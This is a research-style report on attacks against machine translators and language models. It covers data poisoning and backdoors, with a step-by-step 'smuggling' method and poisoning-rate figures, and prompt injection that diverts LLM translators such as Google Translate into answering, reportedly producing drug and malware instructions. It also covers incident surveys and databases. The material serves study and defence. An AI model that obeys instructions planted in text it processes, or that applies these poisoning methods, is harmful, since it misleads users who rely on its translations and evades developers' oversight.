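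The largest test used the design that won the 2019 WMT contest for German-to-English translation. Its training set had 29.6 million translation pairs, including 6,356 correct examples of "immigrant".

| False pairs planted | Share of training set | Success rate | BLEU on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | – | 40.7 |
| 512 | 0.0017% | 0.9% | 40.4 |
| 1,024 | 0.0035% | 15.6% | 40.7 |
| 2,048 | 0.0069% | 53.0% | 40.8 |
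| 4,096 | 0.014% | 87.3% | 40.8 |
| 8,192 | 0.028% | 96.4% | 40.6 |

BLEU hardly changed, so an ordinary quality test would not reveal the attack. Surprisingly, the attack worked about half the time with 2,048 false pairs, even though there were three times as many correct ones. The planted and test sentences came from the same pool, so they probably resembled each other, and the attack might work less well on other kinds of text.

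If 35% of planted pairs pass the miner, an attacker would have to publish about 5,800 to get 2,048 into the training set. Xu and colleagues call an attack with 4,096 pairs highly costly because it might take dozens of web pages. Publishing that many pages seems a small obstacle for an experienced spammer, but the attacker would also need crawlers to collect them.

The attack's success depended heavily on which stage of training was poisoned. When the researchers poisoned only the first stage and then fine-tuned on clean data with correct examples of the phrase, the average success rate never rose above 3%. When they planted 32 false pairs in the fine-tuning data of the 2019 winner, the attack succeeded almost 80% of the time. A developer with limited time should therefore check the fine-tuning data first.

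The paper's other defences are mostly suggestions, such as searching for insults near the names of well-known people. The experiments do support adding many verified translations of a sensitive phrase in advance, but the developer has to guess which phrases an attacker will choose.

### Planting text in one language

In *Putting words into the system's mouth* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021), much of the same team attacked back-translation. One aim was to make a German-to-English translator call Albert Einstein "dopey" whenever a German text mentioned him.

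Suppose the attacker publishes the English sentence "The physicist dopey Albert Einstein was born in Ulm." The attack works best if the developer's English-to-German model leaves out "dopey", because the English sentence is then paired with a German sentence that lacks the insult. If the model translates the word, the pair is accurate and teaches the new translator nothing false. Omissions are common. When the researchers put "reprobate" before Einstein's name in one long sentence, two commercial services dropped the word in five of six translations.

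The simpler version of the attack adds the insult to many sentences and hopes for omissions. The other version, which the researchers call smuggling, selects the sentences in advance:

1. The attacker adds the insult to English sentences and translates them into German.
2. A program keeps only the sentences whose translation omits the insult but still contains the name.
3. A language model writes new endings for these sentences, which provides more material.
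4. The program translates the new sentences and again keeps only those that lose the insult.

The table shows how often the added word appeared in translations after the team planted 1,024 sentences. The clean training data had about 200,000 sentence pairs and the same number of unpaired English sentences.

| Planted phrase | Uses of the name or noun in the clean data | Uses of the added word | Success without selection | Success with smuggling |
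|---|---|---|---|---|
| "madman Van Gogh" | 14 | 6 | 91.8% | 92.9% |
| "dopey Albert Einstein" | 21 | 1 | 68.8% | 50.4% |
| "wholesome cigarette" | 77 | 4 | 55.6% | 53.5% |
| "flat earth" | 342 | 293 | 2.6% | 40.1% |

"Earth" and "flat" are both common words, so the training data contained many correct uses of them, and only the smuggled sentences had much effect. Selection also helped when the attacker planted fewer sentences.

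Selecting the sentences mattered most with more training data. When the translator was trained on 5 million sentence pairs and 5 million English sentences, 1,024 unselected sentences made it call Einstein dopey only 0.7% of the time, while smuggled sentences had a noticeable effect from 256 upwards. Google Translate worked nearly as well for the selection as the developer's own English-to-German model, so the attacker doesn't need that model.

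As a defence, Wang and colleagues repeated the clean sentence pairs during training to give them more weight. On the smaller training set, this weakened the attack but lowered the BLEU score by more than 2 points. On the larger set, the smuggling attack still succeeded 43% of the time when they repeated the clean pairs eight times. A developer could avoid the risk by giving up back-translation, but on the smaller set that would have lowered BLEU from about 23 to 18.9.

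### Reaching a large language through a small one

Many translation systems handle dozens of languages in one network, so false examples in one language can affect others. In *Backdoor Attacks on Multilingual Machine Translation*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) planted false examples only in the Malay-to-Javanese part of the training data and tested translation from Indonesian to English. Malay and Indonesian share many words, and few developers can check Javanese.

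The most effective method hid false Indonesian–English pairs among the Malay–Javanese pairs. It succeeded about 20% of the time, although the planted data made up less than 0.01% of the total. But a simple program that identifies languages would have removed about half of the planted pairs. Another method replaced single words in real Malay–Javanese pairs and succeeded about 13% of the time. More than 97% of the altered pairs passed each of the two filters the team tried.

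### Mistranslations that looked like sabotage

In January 2016, Google Translate turned the Ukrainian for "Russian Federation" into the Russian for "Mordor", the evil land in *The Lord of the Rings*. It also translated "Russians" as "occupiers" and the surname of the foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, as "sad little horse". These terms resembled language some Ukrainians had used since Russia annexed Crimea. The Independent's *Google says Russian translation error* reported that protesters appeared to have caused the errors.

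Google said the errors arose automatically, because its software looks for patterns in hundreds of millions of documents. Users could also suggest translations at the time, but according to the BBC's *Google translated Russia to 'Mordor' in 'automated' error*, the errors did not come from those suggestions. That leaves at least two possibilities. Someone may have planted false translations on the web, or Google may have collected articles and jokes whose writers used "Mordor" for Russia without thinking of translation software. Only the first is a poisoning attack, but both could produce the same output.

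The Hong Kong case is harder to interpret. In June 2019, during mass protests against a planned extradition law, users found that Google translated "I am sad to see Hong Kong become part of China" into a Chinese sentence that began "I am happy". Hong Kong Free Press (2019) reported that the news agency AFP reproduced the error, including with some other place names, and saw a correct translation an hour later. Google again said that an automatic system had made an unintentional mistake.

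In the Google support thread *Is Google a mouth piece for China?* (Lin, 2019), a forum volunteer suspected that people had abused the tool for suggesting translations, but had no inside information. Another user reported that one wording failed for Hong Kong and Tibet but worked for the United States, and that it also worked when England replaced China. Google replied but did not address whether outsiders had caused the error.

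The blog Language Log covered the case in *Google Translate sabotage* (2019), but the linguist Mark Liberman offered an innocent explanation in the comments. Translation systems favour word sequences that are common in the target language, regardless of the source text. Chinese text about Hong Kong joining China presumably expresses happiness far more often than sadness. That would also explain why the error affected some places and not others, so the forum user's pattern is weak evidence of an attack. The quick correction doesn't show whether there was an attack either, since Google could have corrected the phrase whatever the cause.

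Users' suggestions are a more plausible cause of a mistake in 2016, when Microsoft's Bing translated "Daesh", an Arabic name for Islamic State, as "Saudi Arabia". Mamdouh Najjar, a Microsoft vice president in Saudi Arabia, said Bing could adopt a translation as its default after more than 1,000 people had suggested it. According to Digital Journal, he thought this had probably happened, but the cause remained uncertain. If suggestions did cause the mistake, they could have come from an organised campaign or from many people sharing a joke.

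Google also said, in its tips for contributors, that it would use their translations to improve quality and that their ratings helped it choose between alternatives. It did not say how many people had to agree. Google (2024) has since switched the tool off, though users can still send feedback on a translation.

A false translation alone can't show that someone caused it deliberately. Stronger evidence would be a set of nearly identical false translations in the training data, published at about the same time on related websites, or a burst of matching suggestions from new accounts. Google and Microsoft could have looked for such traces, but neither appears to have published any.

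### How few documents poison a language model

Research on large language models suggests that the number of documents needed for a poisoning attack need not grow with the training set. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. They planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Here the trigger made the model produce gibberish. The attack worked on every size of model with 250 planted documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

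In another test, a trigger made an existing model switch from English to German. Success again depended mainly on the number of planted examples rather than their share of the training data. More training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. The team did not test whether a backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues planted a different harmful behaviour in 0.1% of the initial training text and then did all the later training on clean data. The trigger still worked for 92.7% of test prompts on the largest model, which has 4 billion parameters, and 13.1% on the smallest. These rates count a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts worked. A rarer, more artificial trigger reached only 10.5% on the largest model. The attack still had some effect when only 0.0005% of the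 initial training text was poisoned. That is about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in Souly's 250 documents.

An attacker also has to get the documents into the training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that a comment posted on a web page would get in. Comment sections appeared on 3.4% of pages. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the extraction of text from the page, and 5.5% of those pages passed the quality filters. Multiplying these rates gives a chance of about 0.13% per page, so an attacker who tried pages at random would need about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. An attacker who skipped pages without comment sections would need about 6,300, if all the sites accepted the posts.

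At least one page made to disrupt AI training has reached a public training set. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) describes a search of 443 million documents in FineWeb, a widely used collection, that found one page generated by Nepenthes, a tool website owners use to trap AI companies' crawlers in a maze of such pages. One page is far fewer than 250, and this one had nothing to do with translation.

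### Do these numbers apply to translation?

An attacker can't use the figure of 250 to estimate how many documents it would take to make a language model mistranslate "immigrant". Souly's trigger had no competing meaning, whereas a common word has thousands of correct translations in the training data. In Xu's large test, 512 false pairs had almost no effect. The figure may be more relevant to new politicians' names or rare place names, which have few correct examples.

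It is also unclear whether a false translation would survive later training. Graf and colleagues planted opinions, such as "Citroen is better than Renault", which resemble a false translation more than gibberish does. In their largest model, the planted text raised the preference for the favoured company by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after fine-tuning. In the smallest, 7.4 of 18.6 points remained. The effect faded more in larger models, whereas Hu's backdoor grew stronger with size. The two studies used different behaviours, triggers and training, so their results don't show which pattern a false translation would follow.

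Evidence also conflicts on whether a backdoor spreads between languages. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a test of GPT-4o in which poisoning one or two languages affected more than ten others, generally with over 90% success. Its own experiments on other models found almost no transfer. Even without transfer, speakers of less widely used languages may face a greater risk, because the same amount of poisoned text makes up a larger share of what is available in their language.

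There appears to be no published test in which researchers planted a false translation of a phrase in a language model's initial training data, completed the usual later training, and then asked the model to translate that phrase.

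## Instructions hidden in text given to language-model translators

A translator built on a general language model may follow an instruction in the source text instead of translating it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Attempting it requires only the ability to write a sentence. Unlike poisoned training data, an injection affects only the text that contains it, but the attacker can write it at any time.

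### Why a model may obey the text it should translate

A language-model translator typically puts the customer's text into a template with fixed wording, such as "Translate the following text into French". The model receives the template and the text as one stream of tokens, with no separate channel for the developer's instructions. Developers can mark where the customer's text begins, but the model may still follow instructions in that text.

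Ordinary text is full of instructions that a translator should translate, such as "chop the onion" in a recipe or "answer question 3" in an exam paper. Deleting every instruction from the source text therefore isn't an option.

*Prompt injection in Google Translate reveals base model behaviors behind task-specific fine-tuning* (2026), a LessWrong forum post, argues that a model confuses instructions with text to be translated because it has to understand a sentence to translate it. Training to follow instructions must also play a part, because older translation networks, which never had that training, process the same sentences without carrying out the instructions in them.

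*A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) separates prompt injections that people write by hand, in understandable language, from those that a program finds by optimisation. Unlike the optimised changes to text described earlier, a handwritten injection needs no gradient, surrogate model or large number of queries, though the attacker may have to try several wordings. It counts as an adversarial attack under the broad definition but not the narrow one.

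In one of the first well-known demonstrations, in September 2022, the data scientist Riley Goodside asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to translate a text into French. The text included an instruction to ignore that request and output a mocking phrase, which the model did. According to Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Goodside then tried increasingly complex ways of preventing the attack, including a warning in the prompt that the text might contain tricks. The Decoder noted that the attack required no programming knowledge and was easy to copy.

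### Are larger models easier to divert?

Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024), in *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, tested whether a model's size affects its resistance to hidden instructions. They took 817 English questions from a test of factual knowledge and translated them into German, French, Romanian and Russian with mBART50, a translation network they chose because it has no tendency to answer questions. Before each question, they added an instruction to answer it instead of translating it.

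They ran these texts on six families of models, the smallest with 61 million parameters and the largest with 175 billion. All the translations were into or out of English. The experiments on OpenAI's models cost about $200.

BLEU was unsuitable because an answer that repeats the question's words can outscore a good translation, by 39 to 23 in one example. Sun and Miceli-Barone therefore counted how many outputs ended in a question mark, as every correct translation should. However, a model that copies the English question also passes this test. Some of the Llama 2 models did this, and the researchers excluded those results from their conclusions about model size.

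The attack worked better on larger versions of some models. When OpenAI's older models translated from English into German or French, their accuracy peaked at the second or third of four sizes and then fell sharply. Larger versions of the basic Llama 2 models were also easier to divert when they translated into English without an example in the prompt.

Larger models did not always perform worse. Two newer OpenAI models reversed the decline, although they were the same size as the largest older ones. Adding one sample translation to the prompt prevented the steady decline in Llama 2. The chat versions of Llama 2 got worse and then better as size increased, and the T5 models showed no clear trend. Training and prompting therefore seem to have mattered at least as much as size.

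The study also found that models were more likely to answer English questions than questions in other languages. The share of outputs that ended in a question mark, averaged over all the models tested, was as follows:

| Translation | Ordinary question | With the added instruction |
|---|---|---|
| German to English | 90.4% | 62.9% |
| English to German | 73.1% | 48.6% |
| French to English | 92.6% | 73.4% |
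| English to French | 73.9% | 54.5% |

Sun and Miceli-Barone suggest that English questions distract the models more because English is their strongest language. But most of the difference was already there without the attack, which lowered the averages by 19 to 28 percentage points in each translation direction. The averages also cover different sets of models, because the T5 models translated only from English.

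### Which translators resisted in the 2024 contest

The same researchers then tested the systems in the 2024 WMT contest with five kinds of injection (Miceli-Barone and Sun, 2024, *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation*). The simplest again put one sentence in front of the question. The others imitated the end of a finished translation and the start of a new task. Some of these included a sample answer or were written in JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data.

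The measures included the question-mark count and a language model's (GPT-4o mini's) classification of each output as a translation, an answer or something else. The table shows the results for the simplest attack, averaged over all language pairs. The first figure in each cell is for ordinary questions and the second is for questions with the added instruction.

| Type of translator | Output without a final question mark | Output judged to be an answer |
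|---|---|---|
| General-purpose language models | 2% → 38% | 6% → 46% |
| Language models fine-tuned for translation | 2% → 5% | 6% → 26% |
| Commercial online services | 0% → 6% | 7% → 14% |
| Other designs | 22% → 28% | 6% → 22% |

General-purpose models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, were the easiest to divert by both measures. For the fine-tuned models, the two measures give different success rates for the attack. The judge classed at least 21% of those models' outputs as answers even though they ended in a question mark. Answers seldom end that way, so the judge probably mistook many translations for answers, and the true rate may be closer to 5% than to 26%.

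With more elaborate injections, the general-purpose models tended to produce more outputs that were neither a translation nor an answer. The judge put 6% of their outputs in this category with the simplest attack and 31% with the JSON format that included a sample answer. An attacker who only wants to prevent a translation gains as much from these outputs as from an answer.

The contest did not compare different sizes of the same model. Systems that translated ordinary questions better also tended to resist the attacks better, but translation quality accounted for only about 14% of the variation in attack success. The earlier finding about English did not hold consistently. In the two language pairs without English as the source, general-purpose models were 23 percentage points less likely to answer when the simplest attack was in English. The online services generally coped worse with English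 attacks.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

No published study appears to have repeated the comparison of model sizes on translators from 2025 or 2026, so it is unknown whether larger current models are easier or harder to divert. Developers still take precautions. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) translated its test material with a prompt that tells the model to treat the source strictly as text and not to follow instructions in it. The translation prompt in *MDER-DR* (2026), a paper on question answering, tells the model twice not to answer the question, the second time in capital letters. Both teams were translating instructions and questions for their own research and did not expect an attack, but apparently thought the model might act on the text by accident.

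Some new translators are trained to follow more instructions. *Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026* (2026) describes a model trained to translate in a formal or informal voice, use a given glossary and preserve structured formats such as JSON. It learned partly by imitating a larger, general-purpose model. This training might help the model distinguish the customer's instructions from the text it is translating, or make it more likely to follow instructions wherever they appear. Researchers could test this in the 2026 contest, because WMT (2026) lets people who submit special test sets specify the prompt too.

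### When Google Translate answered questions

The best evidence on a current product comes from users of Google Translate. In early 2026, the Tumblr user Argumate posted screenshots of the service answering questions it should only have translated. The input was a question in Chinese followed by a request in English to answer it.

In the LessWrong post, a repeat of the tests on 7 February 2026 gave the same results for all but one of Argumate's questions. The attack also worked with Japanese, Korean, Arabic and French questions, but not for translations from English into other languages or when the request was in another language. Small changes to the wording could make it fail, and one question, asked repeatedly, got an answer only about half the time.

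Some commenters on the post could not reproduce the behaviour, and one got an answer in a desktop browser but not when the browser identified itself as a phone. Android Authority's *People are getting Google Translate to chat instead of translate* (2026) reported on 9 February that only the Gemini-based "Advanced" mode was affected, and that switching back to the older mode avoided the problem. This agrees with the 2024 contest, in which general-purpose language models were the easiest to divert. Haines's *Google Translate PWNED* describes a failed attempt on an account without the "Advanced" mode.

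Many of the screenshots people shared showed answers claiming that the service was conscious. These answers reveal little about the model, because others claimed that the service was wearing trousers and worked as a teacher, and one about its hair contained an unfilled placeholder for the colour. The answer identifying the model as Gemini 1.5 Pro is no more reliable. The Decoder's *The new Gemini-based Google Translate can be hacked with simple words* notes that nobody outside Google knows which model the service uses.

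The Decoder also reports that a well-known tester who uses the name Pliny the Liberator got the service to produce instructions for making drugs and malware. This suggests that Google's safeguards against dangerous answers were weaker in the translator than one would expect in a chatbot, although the screenshots don't show how often the attack worked or whether the instructions were correct.

Google had not commented by the time of Android Authority's report, and there appears to be no public record of a fix. The failed attempts to reproduce the behaviour don't show that Google fixed it, because the company was still introducing the new mode and may have served different models to different users. In *Get more context and understand translations more deeply* (26 February 2026), Sheets announced that Google Translate would offer alternative translations and advice on when to use them. Slator's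 *Google Updates Translate with AI-Powered Context and Interactive Features* (2026) describes this as a step towards an assistant.

That change could make one possible defence harder to apply. Haines suggests that Google check whether each output looks like a translation before showing it. Such a check could block a drug recipe, but it has to allow more kinds of output if the product also explains its translations. It would also miss a fluent but false translation.

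The LessWrong author considered reporting the problem to Google but understood that its reward programme excluded prompt injection. Google's (2023) rules excluded misleading or forbidden content that people generate in their own session. That exclusion is reasonable when users can mislead only themselves, but translators often process text that someone else wrote. A later version of the rules offered up to $20,000 for serious flaws, but Android Authority's *Google's ready to pay up to $20,000 if you can break Gemini* (2025) reported that merely embarrassing the model would not qualify.

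### Who could be harmed

The mildest harm is a failed translation. Both the experiments and the Google Translate tests produced this, and a user can often spot it because the output doesn't fit the context. Translation can also fail when the text contains no instruction. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B refused to translate some social media posts that it treated as offensive or harmful. With a plain prompt, it refused up to 3% of the posts in a dataset, and up to 8% when the prompt also told it to preserve swear words. An author might exploit this by adding offensive words to a text, though nobody appears to have tested it as an attack.

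A false translation is more dangerous. Suppose a landlord sends a tenant a contract in a language the tenant can't read, and includes a sentence telling any translation software to state a lower rent. The sentence is in plain view, but the tenant can't read it and relies on the software. Most earlier attacks on translators had to look natural to people who read the source language, but this one only has to go unnoticed by someone who doesn't. The landlord could also hide the sentence from other readers with white text or invisible characters.

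Goodside's demonstration showed that instructions in a source text can control the output, but he was testing the model himself. There is no documented case of a planted instruction giving an unsuspecting reader a false translation. The LessWrong tests did not cover Google's translation of whole documents or websites, where such an attack would be most useful. If it worked on a popular web page, it could mislead many people at once. According to Yao (2026), in *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate*, the service has one billion users, but the reports concern only its newer mode.

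The potential harm is greater when the model can also act. ETtoday's *Gemini語音助理爆安全漏洞！智慧家庭設備恐輕易被遠端操控* (2026) describes an attack by the security company SafeBreach on Google's Gemini assistant, which can control household devices and edit contacts. The researchers sent a message that began with a harmless question in the user's language and continued with an instruction in a language the user couldn't read. When the user said yes, the assistant could treat the reply as permission to carry out the instruction. SafeBreach reported the attack to Google in August 2025, and Google reduced the risk that November by changing how it classifies content. Fadilpašić's *Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications* (2026) reports that the instructions could arrive in ordinary app notifications.

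This product test used an assistant, not a translator, and no one appears to have shown the same effect through a translation step. The test does show how an unfamiliar language can hide an instruction from the person who is supposed to approve it. An agent that translates incoming email before acting on it would face a similar risk. Its developer could reduce that risk by preventing the translating model from using tools and treating the translation as untrusted text, but an accurate translation would still pass the instruction on to the next model.

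People have already used hidden instructions against AI tools other than translators. Masnick and Moody, in *prompt injection*, a collection of Techdirt posts, describe a plaintiff without a lawyer who hid instructions in court filings in 2026 and added more after being caught. The likely targets were tools that summarise documents for courts and lawyers. Someone could use the same method on a filing that will be machine-translated, but no such case appears to be on record.

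## How many attacks surveys and incident records have found

Calculating how often people attack object detectors or translators requires the number of attacks and the number of systems or inputs that attackers could have targeted. No public source appears to give both. Surveys have a known number of respondents but depend on what they noticed. Incident databases describe individual cases in more detail, but nobody knows how many they miss.

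### What 139 practitioners had seen

For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 139 people who work with machine learning whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. The anonymous survey reached at least 26 countries. Twenty-four respondents (17.3%) said yes and were asked to describe what had happened.

| What the reply described | Respondents | Share of all 139 |
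|---|---|---|
| Evasion attack | 3 | 2.2% |
| Poisoning attack | 2 | 1.4% |
| Data breach | 6 | 4.3% |
| Other ordinary security problem | 4 | 2.9% |
| Nothing, or too little to tell | 9 | 6.5% |

The researchers therefore counted five attacks on machine learning, or 3.6% of respondents. Two of the reports came from people working on self-driving vehicles, who described image recognition errors that led to dangerous path planning. These are the only replies close to object detection, and both respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. The third evasion report described job seekers who spammed a recruitment system. In one of the poisoning cases, a partner company's employees stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data because they feared that automation would replace them.

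Without the two doubtful cases, the share falls to 2.2%. If all nine uninformative replies also concerned attacks on machine learning, the share would be 10%. None of the five replies the paper describes mentions translation.

The sample could bias the result in either direction. About 35 respondents were academics without industry experience, who had few chances to see an attack on a product. But nine people looked at the questionnaire and declined to take part, some because they had never come across the subject, and leaving them out raises the share of respondents who had seen an attack. Only about eight respondents came from organisations that specialise in computer vision. Even if one in ten people in that field had seen an attack, there would be about a 43% chance that nobody in a group of eight had.

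The wording of the question also affected the count. One respondent described users who tested comments to learn what triggered an abuse filter, then shared what they found. These users were looking for a way to evade the filter, but the respondent mentioned them only later in the questionnaire, when asked about a different kind of attack, so the case is not among the five.

### How many systems an outsider can reach

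The numbers may be low partly because outsiders can't reach many systems in the way that published attacks require. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 practitioners what third parties could access. About a fifth to a quarter of them skipped some of the relevant questions, and the percentages below are shares of all 271.

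| What the attacker needs | Share of respondents whose system allowed it |
|---|---|
| The model's internals, and a way to submit inputs | 4.1% |
| A way to submit inputs, without the internals | 34.6% |
| At least 100 queries | about 29% |
| At least 1,000 queries | about 24% |
| Direct access to the training data | 6.6% |

White-box attacks, which make up much of the research on detectors and translators, would have been possible on only about one system in 25. Black-box attacks had more possible targets, but the number of queries they needed was often a problem. Of 11 published black-box attacks that the study compared, eight needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. Only 4.8% of respondents had a limit in that range. Most systems allowed outsiders no queries, fewer than 100, or unlimited queries.

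Roughly a quarter of the systems in the survey would have allowed the 177 to 1,079 queries per picture that PatchBandit typically needed to make a patch. PatchBandit also needs confidence scores, but the survey has no data on how many systems reveal them. The researchers dropped a planned question about this after pretests showed that it was too specific.

The restrictions on training data offer less protection than the table suggests. Most of the poisoning attacks in the comparison altered 10% to 30% of the training data, which few outsiders could do. But in the largest test by Xu and colleagues, planting a false translation required poisoning only 0.014% of the data. About 42% of the respondents who said outsiders had no access to their training data took at least 1% of it from public sources, where an attacker could plant examples.

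The survey's questions also suit online services better than cameras. Someone who walks past a camera in a patterned jumper changes the detector's input without submitting a query, so the operator could truthfully answer that outsiders have no access. The survey may therefore understate how many detectors a person could attack with a printed pattern.

### How another survey could arrive at 99%

Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, reports that 99% of organisations had an attack on an AI system within a year, a far higher figure. The time period covered can't explain the difference, since Grosse's first survey asked about attacks at any time and should have found more.

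The definition of an attack probably explains much of it. An attack on an AI system can include a stolen password for a chatbot account, a data breach at a company that hosts models, or a failed attempt to make a chatbot break its rules. Of the 24 people in Grosse's first survey who reported a circumvention, ten described a data breach or another ordinary security problem. A survey that counted only yes and no answers would have counted those ten as attacks.

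Counting organisations instead of people also raises the figure. An engineer usually knows about a few projects, while an executive may answer for every system the company runs. And an organisation needs only one attack in the year to count. Suppose that a company's chatbot receives 1,000 messages a day and that one message in 100,000 is an attack. The chance of at least one attack in a year is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^365,000 = 97%

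If every organisation ran such a chatbot, a survey with perfect information would find that 97% had been attacked, even though 99.999% of messages were harmless. The 99% figure could therefore be true even if very few messages are attacks. It does not separately measure attacks involving printed patches or altered translations.

A company that sells protection against attacks also benefits from a high number. That is a reason to look closely at the questions and who answered them, though it doesn't make the figure wrong. Respondents can be unreliable even when the researchers have nothing to sell. Grosse's first questionnaire included an invented attack, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model after training. Respondents rated it less relevant than the real attacks, but some still said they were very concerned about it.

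### What the incident collections contain

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, combined earlier reports with new ones into a database of 32 AI security incidents. Many happened because organisations had not followed established good practice in security and privacy. The researchers thought controlling access might help against direct attacks on AI, but they found little scientific work on other measures. They could not thoroughly study the attackers' motives because published reports tended to leave out crucial facts about the company and its system.

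The 32 incidents are useful for studying causes, but not for estimating how often incidents happen, because nobody knows how many organisations would report an incident if they had one.

Other collections are much larger. In July 2026, the OECD's monitor of AI incidents had more than 16,600 entries, and AVID and the AI Incident Database had more than 1,500 each, according to an updated version of *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024). None of these totals is a count of attacks. The AI Incident Database defines an incident as an alleged harm or near-harm involving an AI system, which doesn't require an attacker (*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, 2026). *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) notes that the database's entries include discrimination and misinformation, and the researchers had to filter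 1,130 entries before comparing them with companies' security policies.

The totals also don't show how many entries concern object detection or translation. Adding the totals would count some cases more than once. For example, Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users taught to post abuse in 2016, appears in at least three collections. Counting news reports instead of incidents would inflate the numbers further. In March 2026, the AI Incident Database had 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, about four per incident.

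### Detectors and translators in MITRE ATLAS

MITRE's ATLAS is a public collection of techniques for attacking AI systems, with examples of their use. It is easier to sort because it labels each case study as an exercise, meaning a test by researchers, or an incident. ATLAS had 33 case studies in September 2025, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), and 57 in August 2026, according to EC-Council (2026), a cybersecurity training organisation. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 20 new case studies and wider coverage of language models and AI agents.

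The table covers the first 37 case studies (CS0000 to CS0036) in the July 2026 data from MITRE (2026). The first two rows contain cases whose descriptions name an object detector or a translator as the target. The third row contains cases in which someone used an altered image, a fake video or a disguise against another kind of image or face recognition. Incidents count as use in the wild, and exercises on commercial products or services count as product tests.

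| Target | Laboratory demonstration | Product test | Use in the wild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detector | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Machine translator | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Other image or face recognition | 0 | 3 | 4 |

The only translation case is the attack by Wallace's team on Google, Bing and Systran. This count leaves out about 20 later case studies, and one or more of them could concern a detector or a translator.

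The zeros for object detectors reflect only what MITRE has recorded. The 37 entries omit the stop-sign stickers, the tests on cars, the patterned clothing and the thousands of altered advertisements from the two Chinese platforms.

Three of the four wild cases in the last row involve identity checks, where a single success can pay well. Two people in China hijacked a camera to fool a tax office's face recognition, set up a fake company and fraudulently collected $77 million. In the ID.me case, a man received at least $3.4 million in unemployment benefits using forged driving licences that showed him in wigs. For each licence, he wore the same wig in the selfie that the system compared with it. The system correctly matched the two faces but wrongly accepted the forged licence. The third case is a deepfake tool on sale to criminals, and the entry describes how a buyer could use it.

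The fourth case is the set of phishing pages with altered logos that Apruzzese and colleagues studied. According to MITRE, the logos fooled the model that compares a page's appearance with known brands, but other parts of the same system flagged the pages. The attack was therefore successful if judged by the model's error, but not if judged by the system's final decision. It might not qualify as an incident under the definition proposed by Bieringer and colleagues, which requires harm.

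Of the 37 case studies, 26 are exercises and 11 are incidents. Five of the incidents involve ordinary security failures, such as stolen passwords and malicious software packages. In one of these five, an outside researcher found a badly configured code repository at the face recognition company Clearview AI. None of the 11 descriptions mentions an attacker who optimised an input against a model.

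MITRE also grades each technique by the evidence for it. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" means it has worked in a test on a realistic system, and "realized" means an attacker has used it in a real incident. These grades roughly match the distinction between laboratory demonstrations, product tests and real-world use, but they apply to a technique across all kinds of AI. An incident involving phishing logos can therefore make a technique "realized" even if nobody has used it on a car.

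### Why records show more tests than attacks

An attack enters a public record only if someone notices an error, recognises it as deliberate and makes it public. The expected number of recorded attacks is therefore

N × n × r × p

An attack enters the record only if someone notices it, recognises it as an attack and publishes it. Suppose there were 1,000 attacks, and people noticed 10% of them, recognised 20% of those as attacks and published 10% of the ones they recognised. The record would contain two. Researchers recognise all of their own tests because they know what they did, and they publish a large share of them because they want to publish. A database could therefore contain more tests than attacks even if attacks were hundreds of times more common.

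Nobody has good values for n, r or p. Grosse's second survey asked practitioners how likely they would be to notice an attack, on a scale up to 100. The answers clustered around 50, which suggested that people were guessing, and Grosse and colleagues left the question out of their analysis. n may be very low for hiding attacks, since a successful one raises no alert.

Even when someone notices an error caused by an attack, it may look like an ordinary fault, since object detectors also miss signs in bad weather and translators also drop sentences when nobody is attacking them. Ordinary faults can also be mistaken for attacks. One respondent in the survey of 139 people described what looked like a poisoning attack, in which a very common family of malware had distorted a model's training, but the cause turned out to be a badly configured filter.

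Companies have reasons to keep quiet about attacks they recognise, since a report can embarrass them and help other attackers. Early reviewers of the reporting scheme by Bieringer and colleagues objected that it asked for information a company might not want to share. Most public databases rely on news articles instead of reports from affected companies. The European Union's AI Act now requires some providers of general-purpose AI models to report serious incidents. This particular requirement could apply to the companies behind language-model translators, but it would not cover a company that makes only a detector for security cameras.

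Which attacks ATLAS records depends a lot on who is looking for them. Security companies reported six of the 11 incidents, and the organisations that ran the targeted system or software reported three. No carmaker or camera manufacturer reported any. Customers pay security companies to search for malware, phishing and stolen passwords every day, but nobody is known to search street-camera footage for adversarial clothing.

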